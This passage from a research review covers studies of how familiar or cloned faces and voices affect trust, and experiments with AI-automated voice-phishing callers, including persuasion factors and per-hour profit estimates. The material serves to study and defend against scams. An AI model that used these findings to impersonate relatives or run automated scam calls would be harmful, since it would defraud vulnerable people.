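DeBruine also tried faces blended with celebrities, including the actors Ben Affleck and Sarah Michelle Gellar, and found that the blends gained no extra trust. Tanner and Maeng (2012), in *A Tiger and a President*, found that blending in a celebrity's face did increase trust. They showed 109 students a stock photograph blended with 35% of either the golfer Tiger Woods's face or the face of a man of similar age and looks. On a scale from −5 to +5, students rated the trustworthiness of the Woods blend at 1.75 and of the other blend at 0.95. The reported statistics imply an effect of about d = 0.4. No student mentioned Woods when asked whether the face looked like anyone famous.

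A second experiment, with 179 students, used George W. Bush's face. The Bush blend scored 2.16, against 1.30 for the control blend and 1.27 for the unaltered photograph. But each experiment used only one picture per condition, so an accidental feature of one of the pictures could have produced the difference.

Tanner and Maeng got a better test when revelations about Woods's private life broke in autumn 2009. In late September, before the news, they had asked students how likely they were to buy from a salesman whose face was 35% Woods. They put the same question to new students in the second week of December, at the height of the coverage. In total, 319 people took part. The Woods blend's rating fell from 1.46 to −0.11 on the same scale, while the control blend's rating barely changed, from 1.04 to 1.02. Nobody consciously recognised Woods in either round.

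The fall probably happened because viewers recognised Woods without being aware of it and responded to his new reputation. The picture was identical both times, so its shape, lighting and expression can't explain the fall. Neither can fluency, because the coverage had made Woods's face even more familiar. *Guilty by mere similarity* supports this explanation with a different method. It found that people's automatic reactions to unknown faces, whether positive or negative, matched their reactions to the known faces that the unknown ones resembled.

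The Bush result is harder to explain. Students who thought Bush untrustworthy trusted the blend about as much as those who admired him (r = 0.07). Tanner and Maeng argue that unconscious recognition gives people only a broad sense of whether to approach or avoid someone. In a further experiment with 397 people, the Bush blend seemed to prompt an urge to approach. Participants took an average of 14.2 seconds to solve word puzzles about approaching, such as "advance", beneath the Bush blend and 16.9 seconds beneath the control. Their times on neutral words didn't differ. The experiment couldn't show what caused the urge, and Tanner and Maeng only speculate that it was Bush's link with the presidency. But many people who distrusted Bush presumably wanted to avoid him too, which should have lowered their trust in the blend.

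### AI-made faces of nobody in particular

People often confuse these results with a separate finding that AI-generated faces tend to be rated slightly more trustworthy than photographs, even when the faces depict no real person whom viewers could already trust. Nightingale and Farid (2022), in *Synthetic Faces Are More Trustworthy Than Real Faces*, reported this for 400 faces made with StyleGAN2, a generative adversarial network. Diffusion models have since replaced this type of image generator.

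Lancaster University's *AI faces trusted more than faces of real people warn researchers* describes a later study by Alexis McGuire and colleagues that included diffusion faces. When 169 people sorted 96 faces into real and synthetic, they were right 58.4% of the time. A new group then rated trustworthiness from 1 to 7. Real faces averaged 4.03, GAN faces 4.36 and diffusion faces 4.70, even though people had found the diffusion faces less realistic than the GAN ones. McGuire suggests that different psychological mechanisms drive judgements of realism and trustworthiness.

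Nightingale and Farid proposed that averageness explains the earlier result. A generator trained on many faces tends to produce faces that are close to typical, and people find typical faces more trustworthy. This would explain the Lancaster ranking only if the diffusion faces were also more typical than the GAN faces.

The choice of pictures could also have contributed. Ivory and Nightingale (2026), who work with the same sets of faces, note that the diffusion images came from Adobe Firefly, a commercial generator trained on stock and openly licensed images. The real faces came from a collection of Flickr photographs. People in stock photographs usually have good lighting and a pleasant expression, which may explain part of the extra trust.

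A criminal could make more use of whatever advantage these faces have when inventing a bank official than when imitating a grandson, because making the face more average also makes it look less like the grandson.

### From blended photographs to impersonation

The resemblance experiments tested likenesses that participants did not notice, and researchers often excluded anyone who did. Giang and colleagues, for example, dropped two women who recognised themselves. An impersonator needs the target to recognise the face, as when a grandfather believes he is seeing his grandson. The grandfather's trust then comes from years of knowing the boy, and is probably far stronger than a preference for a vaguely familiar stranger. The d of 0.87 for partners' faces therefore does not estimate how persuasive a deepfake of a partner would be.

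Awareness can even reverse the benefit of familiarity. Weisbuch, Mackie and Garcia-Marques (2003) paired persuasive messages with a person whom participants had previously seen openly, seen only in flashes too brief to notice, or never seen. The unnoticed exposure made the person more persuasive, and this was not explained by participants liking the person more. Open exposure helped only to the extent that it increased liking, and only when nothing reminded participants of it. People seem to discount a feeling of familiarity once they know its source. That might protect someone talking to a disclosed recreation, but a victim of deception thinks the familiarity is genuine and so has no reason to discount it.

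Faces also influence trust less when people have other information. In trust games run by Rezlescu, Duchaine and colleagues (*Unfakeable Facial Configurations Affect Strategic Choices in Trust Games*, 2012), players entrusted 42% more money to partners with trustworthy-looking faces when they had only the face to judge by. The advantage fell to 6% when players also had information about how partners had behaved. The study tested generally honest-looking faces rather than familiar ones, but the voter studies point the same way. In a scam call about an arrest, the target also hears a lot of other information, most of which the caller has invented.

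The tasks in these studies also had much lower stakes than handing over savings. Participants rated photographs, said whether they would buy from a salesman, or risked a few cents. Some of the faces were the participants' own, and most of the others belonged to celebrities or young people's romantic partners, while scams and griefbots copy grandchildren, parents and the dead. Modern generators can produce far better likenesses than the blends in these studies. Kramer and colleagues' AI pictures of celebrities passed as real even with people who knew the faces well, but that experiment tested whether people believed the pictures were real, not whether they trusted the person shown.

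The older experiments are more directly relevant to a subtler use of AI, in which an advertiser or political campaign gives its spokesperson some of the features of someone the viewer knows. Tanner and Maeng suggested something similar for marketing, blending celebrities' faces into those of stock models, partly because viewers who don't recognise the celebrity may be less wary of the advertising than usual. Bailenson and colleagues had already tailored pictures to individual voters with ordinary morphing software, and an image generator could make a moving, talking version from a profile photograph. Whoever did so would have to know how the viewer felt about the person, because the effect can reverse. Woods's features raised the salesman's score by 0.42 points over the control face before the scandal, but lowered it by 1.13 points afterwards.

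## Experiments on familiar voices and trust

Voice cloning lets researchers do with voices what the morphing experiments did with faces. Several have started with the listener's own voice, which is easy to obtain because a participant only has to read a sentence aloud. They can also use it to test similarity attraction directly, which is the tendency to like and trust people who resemble oneself. There is less evidence about the voices of friends and teachers, and the findings conflict.

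### A chatbot with the listener's own voice

Schanke, Burtch and Ray (2022), in *Dynamic Voice Clones Elicit Consumer Trust*, tested whether people would risk money on a chatbot that spoke in a clone of their own voice. Participants in the United States and Canada phoned a free number and read out a consent statement, which gave the researchers a voice sample. Participants then played one round of an investment game on a web page with a partner that was always a computer program.

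Eyal Zamir, who reviewed a later version of the experiment for Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss new research, describes the payoffs. The player starts with $1.25 and must either keep it or send all of it to the partner. A partner who receives the money can either keep everything or roll a die. Keeping everything gives the partner $3.50 and the player nothing. Rolling gives the partner $2.50 and the player $3.50, unless the die lands on 1, in which case the player gets nothing. A partner who cares only about money will never roll, so a player who sends the $1.25 is trusting the partner not to be selfish.

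If the player thinks the partner will roll with probability q, sending the money is worth, on average,

q × 5/6 × $3.50 ≈ $2.92q

which is more than $1.25 whenever q is above about 0.43. The game therefore doesn't demand much trust. A player who doesn't mind risk should send the money even if they think the partner is slightly more likely to keep it than to roll.

Before deciding, some players received a message from their partner, usually a promise to roll the die. The researchers reused messages that people had written in earlier experiments with human partners. Players either read the message or heard it in a standard male computer voice or a clone of their own voice. Others received no message. In every version except the written one, the researchers told some players that their partner was an AI.

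Of the 1,118 players, 75.4% sent the money. The rate was highest, at 89.5%, among those who heard a clone of their own voice and knew that the partner was an AI. That was significantly higher than with the standard voice or with no message. Across the whole experiment, about 75% of players sent the money whether or not they had seen the notice about AI.

The clone did no better than the written promise, however, so it may have made up for the drawbacks of a computer voice without adding any persuasive force. After Schanke and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons, the clone's advantage over the standard voice held only at p < 0.1, short of the usual threshold of 0.05. The standard voice was also male, so women heard a voice of their own sex only if they heard the clone.

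A follow-up with 666 people partly addressed that last problem by adding a group who heard random voices. The researchers measured how much each message differed from the player's own speech in pitch, small irregularities of pitch and loudness, and the balance between tone and noise. The greater the difference, the less often players sent the money. Shared sex could still explain part of this, because men's and women's voices differ so much in pitch. In survey answers, players who had heard the clone tended to picture the agent as demographically similar to themselves.

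*Digital Lyrebirds*, a later paper by the same researchers in *Management Science*, again found that people trusted a chatbot more when it used a clone of their own voice. The effect grew with the clarity and quality of the audio, and the researchers found no evidence that telling players about the AI weakened it.

That looks discouraging for laws that require chatbots to identify themselves, but the experiments tested only one kind of disclosure. Zamir points out that players learned their partner was a bot, but not that it was imitating their voice. They may also have guessed that it was a bot without being told. Schanke and colleagues suspect this happened in their 2022 study, because they had made the clones from rough telephone audio. They contrast their result with a field experiment in China by Luo and others, which used more realistic voices and found that telling borrowers the caller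 was a machine cut loan renewals by 79.7%.

### Strangers who sound like the listener

A clone of the listener's voice is an extreme case of similarity. Jaggy, Schwan and Meyerhoff (2025), in *AI-determined similarity increases likability and trustworthiness of human voices*, studied lesser degrees of it, using recordings of real people. Their software turned each voice into a list of 256 numbers, much like the speaker profile in a cloning system. They then compared two voices, a and b, by the cosine of the angle between their lists:

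similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite.

The software's similarity ratings match human hearing only moderately. The median correlation between its ratings and participants' was 0.37 when participants judged how alike two strangers sounded, and 0.11 when they compared a stranger's voice with their own.

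In the experiment on trust, 93 German participants recorded their own voices and later rated 100 speakers of their own sex, hearing no more than five seconds of each. Participants tended to find speakers more trustworthy and likable the closer the voice was to their own, with median correlations of 0.16 and 0.15. For a typical listener, similarity explained less than 3% of the variation in trust. The effect was stronger among the most similar voices. On a scale from 0 to 1, the fitted curve rises from a trust rating of 0.50 at a similarity of 0 to about 0.61 at a similarity of 0.5. A good clone of the listener's voice would be more similar still, but the curve may not hold there, because the listener might recognise the voice as their own.

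The software's measure predicted trust at least as well as it predicted which voices people thought resembled their own. These results come from separate experiments, but they suggest that people can respond favorably to a similar voice without noticing the similarity, as some viewers did with blended faces.

The University of Cincinnati's *AI can clone your voice. Why that’s powerful — and dangerous* describes a 2026 paper in the *Journal of Marketing Research* by Kimberly Hyun and co-authors. They analysed vocal timbre in more than 7,000 pitches from 14 seasons of *Shark Tank*, a television show on which entrepreneurs ask investors for funding, and in more than 2,000 Kickstarter crowdfunding campaigns. They also ran four experiments with advertisements. Speakers were more persuasive when they sounded like the investor or listener. On Kickstarter, a voice close to the average for the campaign's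 target audience was associated with hundreds of dollars more per contributor.

An entrepreneur who sounds like an investor may also share the investor's age, region or schooling, so the experiments are better evidence than the television pitches. The Kickstarter result also fits poorly with another experiment by Jaggy and colleagues, in which 98 listeners liked average-sounding voices no more than distinctive ones and trusted them barely more. The two teams used different averages, since Jaggy and colleagues compared each speaker with everyone in a German speech database rather than with a particular audience.

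Hyun suggests that a scammer who imitates a loved one would benefit in the same way. But the two analyses measured how similar a voice was to the listener's own or to an audience's average, and neither shows what happens when the listener knows the speaker. Jaggy and colleagues note that close relatives often sound alike, so a grandson's voice might benefit a little from resembling the listener's as well as from being his.

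### A friend's clone and a friend's recording

In *Perception and social evaluation of cloned and recorded voices*, Rosi, Soopramanien and McGettigan (2025) cloned voices from recordings made by pairs of adults who knew each other. Forty-seven of these adults rated recordings and clones of their own voice and their friend's for trustworthiness, attractiveness, competence and dominance. Another 47 people, who knew neither speaker, rated the voices on the same traits.

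People who knew the speaker rated the clones lower than the recordings, or about the same, on trustworthiness, attractiveness and competence, while strangers tended to rate the clones higher. Rosi and colleagues suggest that speech generators pull accents and speaking styles towards a norm that most people like, so a stranger hears a pleasant voice but a friend can hear that something is missing. People who knew the speaker rated a clone higher on all four traits when they thought it was a close match.

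Participants also tended to prefer their friend's voice to their own. Similarity attraction alone would predict the reverse, so knowing and liking someone also seems to make their voice more appealing.

Rosi and colleagues compared a clone of a friend's voice with a recording of the same friend, which shows how much less listeners trust the clone. To measure how much trust the friend's identity adds, they would have needed to compare the friend's clone with a clone of a stranger's voice. Listeners could trust a friend's clone less than the real friend but still far more than an unknown caller.

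### How much of a person a voice carries over

Kuch and colleagues, whose experiment with online creators separated recognition from trust, compared a known person's voice clone with a stranger's. They distinguish three effects a familiar voice could have. In identity activation, the voice reminds listeners of its owner and of their feelings and expectations about that person. In trait transfer, listeners then attribute some of the owner's traits to the new speaker, for instance by judging a cartoon character to be as friendly as the lecturer whose voice it uses. In person reconstruction, they judge the character much as they would judge the lecturer, across many traits.

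Participants first rated the real person from memory. They then rated the same animated character twice, once with each voice. For each trait, the researchers calculated

D = |R(person) − R(character)|

where R is the rating, and predicted that D would be smaller with the known voice. Suppose a student gives the lecturer 6 out of 7 for likability, and gives the character 3 with the stranger's voice and 4 with the lecturer's. D then falls from 3 to 2. The measure can detect the transfer of a bad impression as well as a good one, which a simple average of trust ratings would miss.

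In Study 1, 17 students listened to about 14 seconds of test sentences in a clone of their lecturer's voice. On likability, the average distance was 1.96 with the lecturer's voice and 2.56 with the stranger's, on a seven-point scale. On agreeableness, it was 1.28 and 1.74, on a five-point scale. Competence and the other four "Big Five" personality traits showed no significant differences.

The researchers preregistered their hypothesis and planned tests for Study 2. Of the 208 people who began it, 65 remained after the researchers excluded those who dropped out, failed attention checks or didn't know the creator well enough. Participants had to give the creator's real name and stage name, and to have followed the creator's content in the previous three months. They heard about 43 seconds of trivia statements. The effects on likability and agreeableness disappeared. Only extraversion shifted,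 with an average distance of 1.02 for the known voice and 1.19 for the other (p = 0.041). Trust, which only this study measured, showed no significant change.

Even the extraversion result could easily be a fluke, because Study 2 tested eight outcomes without correcting for the number of tests. If the voice had no effect on any of them, and the outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one "significant" result would be 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. A standard correction divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, giving about 0.006, which the extraversion result misses by a wide margin. The stronger Study 1 result, for likability (p = 0.010), narrowly misses the corrected threshold for seven tests. Kuch and colleagues suggest that the extraversion effect might be real because people convey extraversion through how loudly and energetically they speak, so a clone may preserve it better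 than other traits.

A small effect on trust could also have gone undetected. By a standard calculation, a study in which 65 people each rate both voices has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. In *What Happens When a Virtual Character Speaks With the Cloned Voice*, an earlier paper on the same experiments, Kuch, Withanage Don and colleagues (2026) raise the opposite problem, that a smaller distance may mean only that participants were unsure what to make of the character.

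The followers' written comments are more informative than the scattered trait scores. Followers mentioned recognising the creator's voice 17 times, often adding that it wasn't quite right. They complained about the character's stiff face almost equally often with either voice. Five comments described the stranger's voice as fairly natural or pleasant, but only one described the creator's that way. These numbers are tiny, but they fit Rosi and colleagues' finding that clones appeal more to people who don't know the speaker. Kuch and colleagues conclude that identity activation occurred, but they find only weak evidence of trait transfer and little evidence of person reconstruction.

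### A professor in virtual reality

*Exploring Familiarity and Knowledgeability in Conversational Virtual Agents* (Yang, Guo and Mousas, 2026) reached a different result with another teacher. According to Purdue Polytechnic's *Polytechnic researchers find ‘familiar’ AI-powered virtual agents trusted more*, participants met two AI agents in virtual reality. One looked and sounded like Robert Howard, a professor of game development whom they knew, and the other had a generic appearance. Both were programmed with the same knowledge of game development. Participants rated the copy of Howard as more knowledgeable, trustworthy and likable. The university's account doesn't include the number of participants or the size of the differences, so it is unclear how strong the effect was.

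The experiment also can't isolate the effect of the voice, because the agent's appearance changed with it. The agent talked about game development, which Howard teaches, so anyone who knew that had good reason to expect a copy of him to be well informed. Some of the added trust may therefore have come from his known expertise. Testing a copy of Howard that talked about medicine would help separate the effect of his expertise from that of his familiarity.

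Siqi Guo, one of the researchers, says in the same account that people recognised themselves by features such as glasses or a beret, and felt more immersed when they heard what they took to be their own voice. These remarks seem to describe copies of the participants, as in an earlier study from the same group, *Collaborating with my Doppelgänger* (Guo, Choi and colleagues, 2024). In that study, people solved jigsaw puzzles with virtual characters, some of which resembled them. Participants found characters with voices like their own more likable and believable, but also eerier.

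### False claims in a celebrity's voice

Liking a speaker doesn't necessarily mean believing what they say. In the study by Kuch and colleagues, participants' comments expressing distrust were mostly objections to statements they thought were false, regardless of which voice they heard.

In *Are Familiar Voices More Believable?*, Nawshin, Freel and colleagues set out to test whether a celebrity's cloned voice makes misinformation more convincing. They surveyed 110 people in the United States to find out which celebrity voices are familiar to adults aged 18 to 26. A second study, with 102 people, identified clones of the top six celebrities' voices that kept the original's familiarity to varying degrees. Both studies were preparatory, and the researchers describe the project as work in progress. The graded clones could eventually show whether belief rises steadily as a copy gets closer to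 the original, or whether people are put off by a copy that is close but not exact.

### Why the findings conflict

Poor clones may explain some of the weak results. Kuch and colleagues used two freely available systems, released in 2023 and 2024, and didn't separately measure how natural the voices sounded. Findings that people prefer closer clones of their friends' voices and clearer clones of their own suggest that better copies would earn more trust. Yet Schanke and colleagues' rough telephone clones outperformed the standard voice. Kuch and colleagues suggest that listeners compare a clone of another person's familiar voice with the original, which draws attention to the clone's faults.

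A mismatch between voice and body better explains why the two experiments with teachers differed. The Purdue agent copied the professor's face as well as his voice, whereas the students in Study 1 heard their lecturer's voice coming from an animated character. Guo and colleagues also found that characters were most believable when their voice and appearance resembled the participant to the same degree. But mismatch can't explain everything, because Rosi and colleagues' participants were judging voice samples and still didn't rate clones of their friends' voices above the recordings. An ordinary phone call has no face to clash with the voice, which is one reason to test compliance with scam requests separately.

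Participants in both of Kuch and colleagues' studies complained that they had too little information. The Purdue agents were conversational, which gives people more chance to form an impression. Longer contact could also expose a clone, since Barrington and colleagues found that people detect clones better in longer clips. Jaggy and colleagues' listeners needed only five seconds to favour voices like their own, though the preference was slight.

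The closeness of the relationship can't explain why the two experiments with teachers disagree, since both copied someone the participants knew from a university. Closeness may still matter a great deal in other cases. A wife or a grandfather has stronger feelings about the speaker than a student or a fan does, which should make a good clone more persuasive. They also remember the voice in more detail, so a bad clone should be more jarring. Kuch and colleagues list family members among the relationships that researchers still need to test.

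The studies by Kuch and colleagues and the Purdue experiment asked people to judge an obviously artificial character. A scam caller posing as a grandson needs the listener to believe he is the grandson (identity activation), not to attribute the grandson's traits to someone else (trait transfer). The weak trait transfer that Kuch and colleagues found is therefore more reassuring about virtual assistants with familiar voices than about scam calls.

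## Simulated scam calls

Researchers can't take people's money to measure how often cloned-voice scams work, so they use substitutes: recordings that people judge, role-play with invented secrets, and surprise calls that ask for very little. The largest of these studies, *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2026), tested 4,100 adults in the United States. Each person heard one recording or read one transcript, chosen at random from 37 versions, and said whether they would do what the caller asked.

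The versions came from five scripts. Two were account-support calls, one naming MasterCard and one naming Gmail. A third asked for a donation, a fourth involved the police and a grandmother, and in the fifth a sister was in distress. The AI voices came from six systems: Meta's Llama Full Duplex, Google's Gemini, OpenAI's Advanced Voice Mode, Sesame, Play.AI and ElevenLabs. Human recordings served as a baseline. (Half of the research team worked at Meta.)

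The compliance rate across all five scripts was 16.5%. The distressed sister script, which used a voice cloned with ElevenLabs, had the highest rate, at 36.1%. Both figures count "unsure" answers as well as "yes" answers as compliance, but on a real call, someone who is unsure might pay or might hang up and call their sister. Participants were judging a recording, with no money at stake and no relative in danger. Real fear might raise the rate, as might a live caller who can answer objections, though the target of a live call can also ask questions.

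Participants heard ready-made recordings assigned at random, so the cloned voice was a stranger's, and they had to imagine it belonged to a relative. The 36.1% therefore shows how persuasive the story was, but not how much a familiar voice would add, because none of the recordings had one.

The study's other results confirm that the story matters a great deal. Heiding and colleagues compared the scripts by their odds of compliance, p/(1 − p), where p is the compliance rate. The odds for the cloned sister script were 5.33 times those for the MasterCard script. The sister script's 36.1% compliance rate means odds of 0.361/0.639, or about 0.56, so the MasterCard odds were about 0.11 and its compliance rate was just under 10%. The donation and grandmother scripts each had about three times the MasterCard odds, while the Gmail script did no better than MasterCard.

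The donation script allows the cleanest comparison with the two account scripts, because the researchers produced all three with the same five AI voices. Changing the story alone tripled the odds of compliance. When a human read the donation script, 32.6% complied, nearly as many as for the cloned sister. An average of 111 people judged each version, so the margin of error is about nine percentage points, too wide to show whether a stranger collecting for charity is more or less effective than a "sister" in trouble.

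### What made the callers persuasive

Participants also rated how persuasive, trustworthy and human the caller seemed. Persuasiveness ratings predicted compliance best, whether or not people thought the voice was AI. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because people who have just decided to comply will naturally rate the caller as persuasive, so the two answers may be measuring nearly the same thing.

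In harmless test conversations, listeners rated Sesame and the ElevenLabs clone as sounding as human as a real person. When the same systems read scam scripts, ratings fell on every measure. Ratings of written transcripts fell too, so the content of a scam evidently makes people wary, even as it persuades some of them to help. Speech could add to the wariness, since in 12 follow-up interviews, several people told Heiding and colleagues that the AI voices had made them more suspicious than the same words in writing.

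That suspicion extended to human callers. Listeners identified AI voices as AI 70.3% of the time, but recognised human callers as human only 24.3% to 45.8% of the time, depending on the recording. The formula used earlier to separate sensitivity from suspicion gives a d′ between about −0.2 and 0.4, so people could barely tell the two apart and mostly answered "AI". Bhatti and colleagues found a similar tendency to doubt human readers of scam scripts, and Müller and Choong found growing doubt about real speech in general. People who often used AI were no better at spotting it.

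### Live calls from an automated caller

An earlier experiment used real telephone conversations. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called ViKing that transcribed what the other person said, used GPT-4 Turbo to write a reply and spoke the reply aloud. GPT-4 Turbo is now several generations old. The system used stock voices from ElevenLabs and did not clone anyone's voice.

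The 240 participants played a secretary at an invented company and took three calls each. Two callers were harmless, such as a courier asking for the address. The third tried to get one of three secrets: the chief executive's direct number, the secretary's password or the secretary's social security number. Participants didn't know that the callers were machines or that one of them was attempting a scam. In all, 124 people (52%) gave the secret away. They gave away the direct number most often (61%) and the password least often (44%).

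Figueiredo and colleagues gave four groups of 60 people progressively stronger warnings. When the instructions only asked them to be professional, 77% disclosed the secret. A general reminder that secretaries shouldn't give confidential information to unknown callers reduced the share to 58%. Listing examples, such as passwords and direct numbers, reduced it to 38%. Telling people that phone fraudsters had already attacked the company reduced it only slightly more, to 33%. The researchers ran the groups one after another instead of assigning people at random, but chance differences between groups are unlikely to explain such a large and steady fall.

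Role-play probably inflates all these rates, because the secrets were fictitious and participants who wanted to be good secretaries may have felt that refusing callers would spoil the exercise. The researchers warn against extrapolating the rates to real life, but how people refused is more useful. Of the 116 people who kept the secret, 48 put the caller off, for instance by offering to pass the request to a colleague or asking for an email, which works however convincing the voice is.

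ViKing also provides a baseline for calls that imitate familiar voices. It got a third of warned participants to disclose a secret while posing as someone they had never heard speak, such as an IT technician.

### What an automated caller would earn

Heiding and colleagues found no sign that today's AI voices are unusually persuasive, so they argue that the voices are dangerous mainly because they make scam calls cheap. They estimate that a human caller on US wages would lose $27 an hour. Calls using Llama, OpenAI and Play.AI voices would also lose money, while Gemini, Sesame and ElevenLabs would make a small profit.

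Building the system would take about 260 hours of an engineer's time at $62 an hour, or $16,120. The researchers calculate that non-stop calling would recover this in 226 days with ElevenLabs, 282 with Gemini and 655 with Sesame. The hourly profits behind those figures follow by division:

- ElevenLabs: $16,120 / (226 × 24) ≈ $2.97
- Gemini: $16,120 / (282 × 24) ≈ $2.38
- Sesame: $16,120 / (655 × 24) ≈ $1.03

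A single line would need 226 days of calling around the clock, or twice as long if it called for only 12 hours a day because few people answer the phone at three in the morning. But software can run many calls at once, and a hundred lines would cut the 226 days to just over two. The number of days therefore matters less than whether an hour of calling makes or loses money, because extra lines multiply losses as well as profits.

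The profit margin is thin. Hourly profit is R − c, where R is the money taken from victims per hour and c is the hourly cost of running the system. If the average loss per victim stays the same, R is proportional to the success rate. The table shows how far the success rate could fall before the profit disappeared, at three illustrative running costs.

| Assumed running cost per hour | Fall that wipes out a $2.97 profit | Fall that wipes out a $1.03 profit |
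|---|---|---|
| $3 | 50% | 26% |
| $6 | 33% | 15% |
| $12 | 20% | 8% |

A survey about imagined calls can't measure the real success rate precisely, and the real rate could just as easily be higher than the survey suggests. At a running cost of $6 an hour, doubling the success rate would raise the ElevenLabs profit from about $3 an hour to about $12.

ViKing's cost per successful call also depends on its success rate. Figueiredo and colleagues estimated that each successful call cost between $0.50 and $1.16, depending on how wary the victims were. The success rates at those two costs were 77% and 33%, so each attempt cost about 39 cents in both cases. If only one real call in a hundred worked, each success would cost about $39. A scam that takes thousands of dollars would still be profitable at that cost, but one that obtains a phone number of little value would lose money.

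The comparison with human callers depends even more on its assumptions, because few scam operations pay US wages. Fortune (2025) reports a United Nations estimate that hundreds of thousands of workers are trapped in scam centres in Southeast Asia. In an online discussion, the study's lead author, Heiding, acknowledged that a worker in the Philippines earning $2 an hour would still be more profitable than the AI voice models, though he expected that to change in coming years. If he had the same estimates in mind, a human caller would bring in at least $5 an hour before wages, so the operation would profit at any wage below that.

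The study therefore shows that automated calls may be worthwhile for a criminal who would otherwise have to hire Americans. Its figures don't yet give operations with cheap or coerced labour a reason to switch. Such operations may still use AI for parts of the work. Fortune quotes a researcher who says that in some centres AI already writes and sends the first messages to potential victims.

### Calls in a voice the listener knows

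One experiment did clone the voices of people its participants knew. For *You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025), researchers recruited seven pairs of relatives or friends. One member of each pair volunteered their voice for cloning, and the other received a scam call in that voice, apparently from that person's number. After analysing how both members described the experience, the researchers concluded that the combination of voice and number is highly persuasive in getting people to comply with the request. Both the volunteers and the call recipients thought the scam would work best with a family emergency, and saw no ready defence except a codeword agreed beforehand.

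This study is closer to the grandfather's situation than any of the larger ones, but without a control group it can't show how much the voice contributed. Either the friend's name on the screen or the friend's voice might have been enough on its own. Seven calls are also too few to estimate a reliable compliance rate. Even if all seven people had done everything the caller asked, the true rate could plausibly have been as low as 59%.

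An older experiment suggests that a copied voice can deceive people even if the copy isn't good. In *Hello, It's Me* (Wenger, Bronckers and colleagues, 2021), 14 graduate students in computer science at the University of Chicago joined a Zoom interview with two researchers from their own department. One researcher spoke normally, while the other played synthetic clips of their own voice, made from less than five minutes of recordings. Everyone kept their cameras off, supposedly for privacy. Using the synthetic voice, the second researcher asked each student a question about their habits, then asked them to visit a website and finally to give their student ID number. All 14 complied without hesitation.

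In the team's listening survey, people heard famous voices faked with the same software beside real clips, and usually noticed the difference. On Zoom, the students had no real clip to compare, and the human interviewer had told ten of them that the other researcher was unwell, which gave them a reason to excuse an odd voice. None of those ten said afterwards that the voice had seemed wrong, but all four of the others did. If the excuse had no effect, a split this complete would occur by chance only once in 1,001 times.

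Students still heard the flaws in the voice, but the excuse gave a harmless explanation for them. One of the ten had been worried by how ill the researcher sounded. Scammers can use similar excuses, since people don't expect a caller who is crying, injured or on a bad line to sound normal. The four students who had doubts complied anyway. One said that remarking on the voice would have been "quite the insult", and another cited the obviously human interviewer and the trustworthy source of the invitation.

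Because every student complied, the experiment couldn't have shown that knowing the interviewer's voice made students more likely to comply. Wenger and colleagues nonetheless infer that the setting mattered more than familiarity, because the seven students who knew neither interviewer's voice behaved like the rest. The students' trust was also largely justified, since the researcher whose voice they heard really was on the call and the request did come from their department. What they handed over, a student ID number, is also a much smaller thing to give up than bail money.

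### Why a flawed clone might still work

These results seem at odds with the finding by Rosi and colleagues that people rate clones of their friends' voices no higher than recordings, and often lower. But those volunteers were rating a mix of cloned and genuine voice clips. A person who answers the phone has to decide who is calling, and the number on the screen can easily outweigh a slightly wrong voice.

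Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, shows how. The odds that a call is fake, after hearing the voice, are

odds before hearing it × (chance that a clone sounds like this / chance that the real person sounds like this)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the grandfather hears a voice that sounds slightly off, and that a clone is five times as likely as his grandson to sound that way. If one in every 1,000 calls from his grandson's number is fake, the odds that this call is fake are 5 to 999, or about 0.5%. If the call comes from an unknown number, and one in four distressed calls from unknown numbers is fake, the odds are 5 to 3, or about 63%. The voice and his hearing are the same in both cases, but believing a clone that calls from his grandson's number is a reasonable mistake because fake calls from that number are so rare.

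Caller ID is also the factor with the best experimental support. In *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams* (Tu, Doupé and colleagues, 2019), researchers made automated scam calls to 3,000 work telephones at Arizona State University, whose owners did not know about the study. The message claimed to come from the tax authorities or a university payroll office and asked for the last four digits of a social security number. The system recorded only whether the person pressed any digit.

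The researchers randomly divided the telephones into ten groups of 300 and varied the call between groups. The voice was either synthetic or human, and the message either threatened people with a lawsuit or withheld pay, or promised them a refund or a bonus. In one group, the screen showed "W-2 Administration", after an American tax form, while a matching group heard the same message with no name displayed. Tu and colleagues single out the spoofed caller ID as significantly affecting whether people gave up their digits. However, none of the calls used a voice people knew, and the name belonged to an invented office. A grandson's name might have a stronger effect, or it might make people listen more critically.

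Some studies have also tested the effect of people's expectations. Warnings reduced disclosure in the ViKing study, and in the survey by Wenger and colleagues, listeners were more sceptical of fake voices when the instructions mentioned fake speech. The result for the illness excuse is consistent with this, though it is based on 14 people. These findings concern strangers, celebrities and acquaintances, and they don't show whether a warning still helps once a person believes their child is hurt.

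Researchers have barely tested the effect of fear in simulated scam calls. The sister script did well in the study by Heiding and colleagues, but its listeners knew that their own families were safe, and the script differed from the others in both voice and emotion. An experiment that made people fear for a relative would be hard to justify. Tu and colleagues used milder threats about tax and payroll.

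A clone may also be harder to detect when listeners have no genuine recording to compare it with. Kramer and colleagues found that real photographs helped people spot AI pictures of celebrities, but there is no equivalent test for a friend's voice. The gap between the Zoom interviews and the listening survey may reflect this effect, although the two also differed in speakers, setting and task.

*Experiencing Deceptive AI*, an interview study of people deceived by deepfake fraudsters, found that they relied on familiar voices and social context instead of checking who was calling. They more readily believed impersonations of people they knew moderately well, and checked those less often. This could be because they remembered those voices less clearly, or because it is more awkward to call a colleague than a sister to check that a call was real.

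Most discussion of cloning focuses on vocal fidelity, but none of these studies isolates its effect on compliance. To measure that effect, researchers would need to run a version of the seven-pair experiment in which some people hear their relative's clone and others hear a stranger's voice reading the same script, with half of each group seeing the relative's number and half an unknown one. If 26% of people complied with the stranger's voice and 36% with the clone, the experiment would need about 330 people for each voice to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

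## Family-emergency fraud in crime reports and complaint data

Crime reports cover calls in which people feared for a relative, but they seldom contain evidence of how the voice on the phone was produced. The victim of a fake kidnapping in California in May 2026 later wrote a step-by-step account that illustrates this problem.

### Five and a half hours on the phone

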